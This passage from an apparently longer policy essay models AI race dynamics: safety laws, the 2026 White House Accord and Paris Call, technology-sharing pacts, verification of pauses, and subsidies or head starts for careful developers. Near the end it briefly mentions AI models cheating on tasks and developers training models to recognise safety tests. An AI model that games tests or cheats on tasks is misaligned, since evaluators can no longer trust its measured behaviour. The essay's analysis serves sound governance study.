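The law still slows the race overall, but the Chinese company works about 50% harder and each US company's expected payoff halves. The government can act as contest designer for domestic companies, but it also wants to win against foreign rivals, so it is reluctant to use that power.

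A badly chosen law could also raise the shared risk. *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan's simulation of a leading country and a follower, includes a rule that slows the leader whenever its monthly risk of catastrophe would pass a ceiling. If the follower is left out of the calculation, the ceiling lowers the chance that the leader's own AI causes a catastrophe from 75% to 65%. But when the follower is racing too, the ceiling raises the chance of a catastrophe somewhere from 80% to 97%. It slows the leader mainly near the end, when AI is most dangerous, which gives the follower time to catch up. A rule that fixes the leader's capability research at 5% of its computing power and safety research at 25% spreads the delay more evenly, and lowers the chance of a catastrophe somewhere to 41%.

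In 2026 the US government could have acted as contest designer at home but preferred not to. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Contestants also help write the proposals for regulation. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) reports that OpenAI published a blueprint for federal regulation in June, the same week its chief executive met congressional leaders. A company's proposal may be good, but the company has the same reason as a state to prefer rules that suit it.

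### What the White House Accord and the Paris Call leave open

The White House Accord of 29 September 2026 covers how US companies check their AI, but lets them decide how fast to develop it. President Trump signed it with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI. According to Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), the companies agreed to adopt internal controls, hire an independent auditor to assess them and set up a board committee to review the results. Some companies were already taking some of these steps. The accord says it may make sense to turn them into law later.

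None of those steps limits how much computing power a company uses or how quickly it trains its next model. Basu (2026) sums up the terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Audits would work like the safety law in the example if they delayed every company equally, but the accord sets no minimum delay.

Enforcement is weak too. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and expected the companies to police each other (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Rivals have a motive to expose each other's failures, but the accord gives a company no way to make a rival slow down, and the company may want to move just as fast itself. Alex Pascal, who heads Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told the Associated Press that reducing the risks would take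 legal liability, regulation and a fundamental change in the race dynamics.

The Paris Call of 9 November includes several governments but is no stricter about speed. In the French presidency's version, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories say they want advanced AI to be safe and widely available. The Dutch government's version, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), adds that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone.

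*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that six countries and ten companies signed the Call. The companies, which include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, promised shutdown mechanisms, alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate". The text has no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that it lacks enforcement power. A shutdown mechanism might stop a dangerous system after someone has built it, but it does little to slow its development.

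The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. If the call required developers to slow down, it would handicap those that signed and help those that stayed out. Its vagueness may partly explain why companies in the middle of a race were willing to sign it.

### Trading technology for restraint

Rivals can sometimes restrain a race without a designer. Stafford and Trager propose a pact in which the leader shares some of its discoveries and the laggard gives up one line of technology, transformative AI. They use the term for a breakthrough that gives a large and lasting advantage to whoever makes it first.

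In the model, a state that funds research may make a discovery, but may also cause an accident that harms both states. Any discovery could turn out to be transformative AI. Under the pact, only the leader does research. Each time it makes a discovery, it shares an older one with the laggard, so the gap between the states stays the same. If the leader stops sharing or the laggard starts researching, the pact ends for good and the race resumes.

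The leader gains a guaranteed win, the laggard gains technology without paying for research, and both suffer fewer accidents. Whether these benefits are enough depends on the gap between the two. Stafford and Trager give an example in which research produces a discovery 40% of the time, one discovery in ten leads to transformative AI, and the loss from losing the race is four times as large as the gain from winning it.

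| Laggard is behind by | Leader | Laggard | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 discovery | Willing to share | Prefers to race | Race |
| 2 discoveries | Willing to share | Willing to stop | Pact |
| 3 or more | Prefers not to share | Willing to stop | Race |

A laggard one discovery behind has too good a chance of winning to give it up. When the laggard is three behind, the leader is so likely to win that it would rather keep its discoveries than share them. The pact also needs high stakes, because the leader shares only if it badly fears losing. If losing is only as bad as winning is good, the leader refuses the pact at every gap.

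A larger gap does prevent a race when each ordinary discovery is worth little, because a distant laggard then has hardly any reason to do research (the discouragement effect). AI doesn't seem to fit that case well, since even ordinary advances are commercially valuable.

Paying the laggard to stop can fail where sharing technology with it works. While the laggard takes the money and does no research, the gap grows until the leader no longer needs to pay. A laggard that foresees this won't stop. Shared technology keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race if the leader breaks its promise. The sharing pact can survive even if the leader can't see whether the laggard is doing secret research, provided transformative AI is far enough away or accidents are harmful enough.

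In the model, a government that widens its lead from two to three destroys the pact. The model also counts not restricting technology exports as a form of sharing, so export controls would take away what the leader can offer.

Stafford and Trager's real-world example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a ban on spreading nuclear weapons. Countries without them, including several that could have built a bomb within a decade, objected to getting nothing in return. The final text of 1968 promised them access to civilian nuclear technology. Today nine states have nuclear weapons, although about 40 could build them. Security guarantees from allies also helped keep the number low. However, some studies find that civilian nuclear help makes a state more likely to seek a bomb.

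The treaty could separate reactors from bombs, but ordinary AI would be harder to separate from transformative AI because developers use the same chips and many of the same methods for both. The pact also lets the leader do research as fast as before. It removes a competitor, which may reduce the pressure to cut corners, but it doesn't require the leader to take more care.

### How a lead buys time to catch cheating

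A pause by both sides would slow the leader as well, but each would worry that the other was cheating. *Agreements Have a Clock* estimates how much time the leader would have to respond if the follower cheated. In Gan's main example, the follower is six months behind and gets 81% of its initial progress from ideas that spread from the leader. If the leader stops, the follower has less left to copy as it gets closer, so catching up takes 12 months. A leader that discovers the cheating within that time can restart while still ahead.

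The time a secret programme would need shrinks during the pause, even if nobody cheats and the gap stays the same. Both countries keep adding computing power, so a secret programme that starts later will run faster.

For example, suppose a country's payoff is 2.5 if both pause, 1 if both race, and 3.2 if it cheats and the other finds out too late. If the other finds out in time, both race and get 1. A country then gains nothing by cheating if the chance of timely discovery is at least 0.7/2.2, or 32%. The less time there is to discover cheating, the more intensive the monitoring has to be to reach 32%. But neither country will spend more on monitoring than the 1.5 it gains from the agreement, so the agreement fails if reaching 32% costs either country more than that.

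| Months into the pause | Time for the follower to catch up by cheating | Monitoring cost to each country | Worth paying? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months | 0.86 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 | No |

The agreement stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months. It would last 31.8 months if monitoring cost half as much, and would never start if monitoring cost twice as much. If both sides also promised to do the same amount of safety research, and inspectors checked this too, the agreement would last 25.5 months instead of 18.9.

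This argument for a lead differs from the one about discouraging the laggard. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader but was still six months behind, it could catch up in 4.4 months, and the agreement could not start at the original monitoring cost. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, as chip controls might, extends the initial 12 months to 13.3, and halving the rate at which the leader's ideas reach the follower, as better security might, extends them to 14.9.

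But a stronger leader may make the follower less willing to cooperate. The example assumes that each country would get half the control over AI if they raced. If the leader could expect 55%, the follower would gain less from the agreement and have more reason to cheat, and the agreement would last only 10.8 months. Gan treats the lead and these shares as separate inputs, so we can't use the model to determine which effect of a wider lead would be larger.

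The benefit of a pause depends on whether the first country to finish can end the danger from the other's programme. If it can, a 24-month pause by both countries cuts the chance of catastrophe from 80% to 7%. If the follower carries on regardless, the same pause cuts it from 99% to 79%.

Gan chose the payoffs in the example, and they make a race less deadly than it is in the simulation. With the simulation's 80% risk, the leader would rather let a cheating follower overtake it than restart the race. The follower would know this, so no amount of monitoring would deter it. The threat to restart becomes credible only after 6.1 months of safety research have made a race less dangerous. Until then, the two countries would have to hold back without a credible threat to deter cheating. After that, at the original monitoring cost, the agreement is worth keeping only until month 10.4.

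## Should a safety-focused AI developer be given a head start?

The most obvious way for a government to help the most careful AI developer win the race is to give it cheap computing power, but this can make the race more dangerous by encouraging the developer to go faster. A head start avoids that problem, though the developer might not use its lead to improve safety, and the government might pick the wrong company.

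### What each favour does to the recipient

Suppose two equal developers compete in a lottery contest for a prize worth 1, and each unit of effort costs 1. The table shows how both respond when one receives a favour.

| Favour to one developer | What it changes | Recipient's effort | Rival's effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Inputs such as computing power at half price | Recipient's cost | 0.444 | 0.222 |
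| Government contract that doubles the recipient's prize if it wins | Recipient's prize | 0.444 | 0.222 |
| Government contract that pays the same whoever wins | Neither cost nor prize | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Early access to data worth 0.1 units of effort | Head start | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Security help that makes copying harder and raises the rival's cost by half | Rival's cost | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| The rival withdraws | Number of contestants | 0 | 0 |

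Some favours fit more than one row. Data is a head start if it replaces work the developer would otherwise have done, but it acts like a price cut if it makes every later experiment more productive. A contract that pays the same whoever wins has no effect in the model, but in practice it could speed up a developer that is short of money.

The last row is the idea behind a clause in OpenAI's 2018 Charter, in which the company promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" a value-aligned, safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. A typical trigger would be the project having a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

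Such a promise slows the recipient only if every close rival keeps it. With four equal developers, each makes an effort of 0.1875. If one withdraws, the other three each raise their effort to 0.222, and if a second withdraws, the last two raise theirs to 0.25. Total effort falls each time, but the recipient works harder after each withdrawal until it has no rivals left. Any staff or computing power that the others contribute would also lower its costs.

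### Cheaper computing power for one developer

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) studies how the price of computing power affects safety. In its model, each developer divides its computing power between performance and safety, and its chance of winning equals its share of total performance. Better performance can also make a system harder to keep safe. In the main version, any developer can cause a disaster, after which no one gets the prize and everyone suffers a further loss.

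Researchers found that a large enough subsidy to one developer can bring the risk as close to zero as the designer likes. The rival can hardly compete, so the recipient can concentrate on safety. But a smaller subsidy can increase the risk.

The model's equations show how large the subsidy may have to be. Suppose performance is the square root of the computing power used for it. The odds that a developer avoids causing a disaster are 10 times the square root of the computing power it uses for safety, divided by the cube of its performance. The prize is worth 1, the further loss is 0.1, and computing power normally costs 1 per unit.

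| Price the favoured developer pays | Its chance of winning | Its chance of causing a disaster | Rival's chance of causing a disaster | Overall chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full price | 50% | 3.0% | 3.0% | 5.9% |
| Half | 57% | 3.9% | 3.1% | 6.8% |
| A tenth | 69% | 5.4% | 3.0% | 8.2% |
| A hundredth | 79% | 5.5% | 2.6% | 8.0% |
| A thousandth | 85% | 4.4% | 2.3% | 6.6% |
| A ten-thousandth | 89% | 3.3% | 1.9% | 5.2% |

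If a subsidy halves the price of performance, the recipient buys so much more of it that its safety work can't keep up. Even if the subsidy cuts the price to a thousandth of its normal level, the race is more dangerous than it would be with no subsidy.

This example assumes that performance makes safety much harder. If the trade-off is mild enough, even a small subsidy can reduce the risk. According to Jensen and colleagues, when identical developers all pay the same price for computing power, a higher price makes the race safer if a developer becomes less safe when it scales up performance and safety computing together. The example meets this condition, because doubling both kinds of computing cuts the odds of avoiding a disaster in half. A government would therefore do better here to tax computing power for everyone than to subsidise it for one developer.

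The subsidy can also backfire if it goes to the more careful developer. Jensen and colleagues compare subsidising that developer with giving the same subsidy to its rival, and the answer depends on what "careful" means:

- **One developer thinks safety is harder to achieve.** If only the winner can cause a disaster, subsidising this developer is better when the two disagree strongly enough. When they disagree only somewhat, it can be worse.
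- **One developer expects a disaster to cost it more.** Subsidising the less worried developer is often better. That developer would cut corners if it fell behind, whereas the more worried one would give up less safety to compete.

Jensen and colleagues checked these claims numerically for many sets of assumptions but did not prove them. They also assume that every developer wants to win and values safety only because a disaster would leave it worse off. A developer that cared only about safety would behave differently.

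### Choosing a better winner

A contest designer may care more about who wins than about how hard anyone works. Kawamura and Moreno de Barreda (2014) showed in *Biasing selection contests with ex-ante identical agents* that a designer who wants an able winner should give one contestant a head start even if both look the same. If one is more likely to be able, that contestant should get the head start.

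The all-pay auction from earlier sections shows why this works. Suppose each contestant is equally likely to be strong, with a prize value of 2, or weak, with a prize value of 1. The contestants know each other's strength, but the designer doesn't. When they differ, the strong one wins 75% of the time without favouritism. Now the designer picks one at random and gives it a head start of 1:

- If the designer happens to pick the weak one, the strong one works harder and still wins 75% of the time.
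- If the designer picks the strong one, the weak one gives up and the strong one always wins.

The strong contestant's average chance of winning rises to 87.5%. Average total effort, including the cases where both contestants are strong or both are weak, falls from 1.125 to 0.69. Both changes would suit a designer who wants a better winner and a slower race.

But the contest selects the developer who is better at winning, who may not be the more careful one. If testing slows careful developers down and makes them the weak contestants, the same head start cuts a careful developer's chance from 25% to 12.5%. To favour careful developers, the designer has to observe which ones are careful, or at least which are more likely to be.

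*Discrimination in a model of contests with incomplete information about ability* (Pérez-Castrillo and Wettstein, 2016) relies on a different kind of observation. The contest designer wants a high-quality innovation and can't measure quality, but an independent judge can say which entry is best. Quality is ability plus effort, and each contestant knows only its own ability. The designer sometimes does better by promising one of two identical contestants a larger prize.

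In one example, an innovation is worth 3 to the designer if its quality is at least 1, and nothing otherwise. Each contestant's ability is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. If both contestants are offered the same prize, the designer does best with a prize of about 1.82, which gives an expected payoff of 0.274. Offering one contestant 1.84 and the other 1.66 raises the expected payoff to 0.282.

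This gain comes from extra effort, so it is a poor argument for favouring an AI developer if that effort goes into speed. It would be a better argument if the judge could rank systems by safety, because the extra effort would then go into safety.

### Would the recipient spend its lead on safety?

Anthropic recently gave up time in the AI race without being given any special advantage. On November 30, 2026, Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company had delayed training its next model. In the passage quoted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei, the CEO, says the delay would last at least six weeks and was mainly meant to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). No safety incident prompted the delay.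 Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

The delay may cost Anthropic a good part of any lead without slowing the race much, since its rivals can keep going.

Gan simulates three equal labs to estimate how much one lab's restraint achieves. Each lab uses 50% of its computing power to make AI more capable, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. The table shows what happens if one lab cuts its share and the other two respond, and what happens if a rule makes all three cut to the same level.

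| Restrained lab's research share | Rivals' research share | Chance of catastrophe, one lab restrained | Chance of catastrophe, common rule | Share of the common rule's benefit that one lab achieves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |

The rivals slow down a little in these cases, but they speed up in response to a small cut by one lab if the prize for commercial leadership is less than three times the value each lab keeps without winning it.

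In the last row, the restrained lab would take 69 months to finish and its rivals about 20. Under Gan's formula, its chance of winning the prize would then fall from one in three to about 1%. A favour would have to bring its finish forward by about four years to restore an equal chance.

Anthropic is also trying a smaller, repeated form of restraint. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research to improve the capabilities of later ones. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, added this wait to the AI Futures Project's model and found that it delays superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is limited because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly behind. A 60-day wait, the shortest that Amodei proposes for AI companies in general, adds about four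 months, compared with the year or two he had hoped to gain.

Häggström (2026) calls the 14-day promise "lame" in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) considers Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the US lead over China. If so, no realistic head start would be long enough to make the risk very small, even if the recipient spent all of it on safety.

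Many people inside the companies also want a common arrangement. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" AI development. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to pace it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) in September that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" and that companies had to use the extra time for serious preventative controls.

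### Which developer is the safe one?

Anthropic presents itself as a safety-focused developer, and Amodei argues that how dangerous AI becomes depends largely on its developers and the societies that govern them. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic delayed releasing its first Claude model by about six months because it was unsure of the model's safety. He also pointed to constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training models to follow a written set of principles.

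Some critics see Anthropic as part of the danger. Häggström describes it as competing, mainly with OpenAI, in an "extraordinarily dangerous race" towards self-improving AI and superintelligence, and argues that slowing down a little is not enough. Lifland thinks it would be best to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. In a passage Lifland quotes, Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. But he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

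Anthropic could be more careful than its rivals and still not careful enough. Before favouring any developer, a government therefore needs to know both which one is safest and whether that one is safe enough. A developer can also abandon its restraint after receiving the head start.

Test results may not be enough to decide who should get a head start. Suppose a government measures how often AI models cheat on tasks. One developer's model cheats 1% of the time, a second developer's cheats 5% of the time, and a third developer's two models cheat 10% and 60% of the time. If the government relied on this measure, it would favour the first developer and struggle to assess the third. Cheating rates are useful evidence about a model's behaviour, but they don't measure how well a company protects its models from theft or whether it would slow down if it were ahead.

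If a favour encourages its recipient to race, the government has to be more accurate in picking the careful developer. Suppose a careful developer would have a 5% chance of causing a disaster if it won, and a careless one 20%. With equal chances of winning, the overall risk is 12.5%. If a favour raises the recipient's chance of winning to 75% and changes nothing else, it lowers the overall risk as long as the government picks the careful developer more than half the time. But if the favour also encourages the recipient to race, making it 1.3 times as likely to cause a disaster if it wins, the government has to be right at least 76% of the time.

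A noisy test can still help identify the better contestant. In *Selecting the Best when Selection is Hard*, Drugov, Meyer and Möller (2022) studied promotion contests in which the designer sees only rankings. They found that giving early leaders an advantage in later stages improves selection even when luck matters far more than ability. For AI, this would support favouring developers that do well in early safety tests, provided the tests measure the right thing.

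A government could enter the race itself instead of picking a company. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a cautious public developer can improve welfare in some circumstances, although adding a competitor can also speed up the race.

### Competing to look safe

If a government promises an advantage to the safest developer, developers will compete for it before anyone receives it. Like other announced rewards, the promise shifts effort to the start of the race. Whether that is good depends on what developers must do to win the advantage and how the advantage then affects the race.

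If the two equal developers from the first table compete in a lottery contest to be judged safest, they try harder the more the favour is worth to them.

| Favour for the developer judged safest | Total effort to win the favour | Total effort in the race afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.5 |
| Inputs at half price | 0.167 | 0.667 |
| A payment of 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.5 |
| A head start of 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.25 |

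Half-price inputs produce the most effort to look safe, but they increase racing effort by the same amount. A head start produces three-quarters as much effort to look safe as half-price inputs do, and it halves racing effort.

The first contest is useful only if a developer has to be safe to look safe. A developer will train its model to recognise the tests if that raises its score more easily than making the model behave well everywhere. Secret and changing scenarios would make this harder, as would inspectors who can examine the company's security and research as well as its models. The best tests would reward work that is useful even if the developer who did it loses, such as better security or published safety methods.

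A government could also make the favour conditional on what the recipient does later. Jensen and colleagues suggest studying contracts in which a developer gets cheaper computing power in return for committing to a certain level of safety. A government can legally enforce such a contract against a domestic company, but it would have to be willing to withdraw the favour from a company it had chosen to help win.
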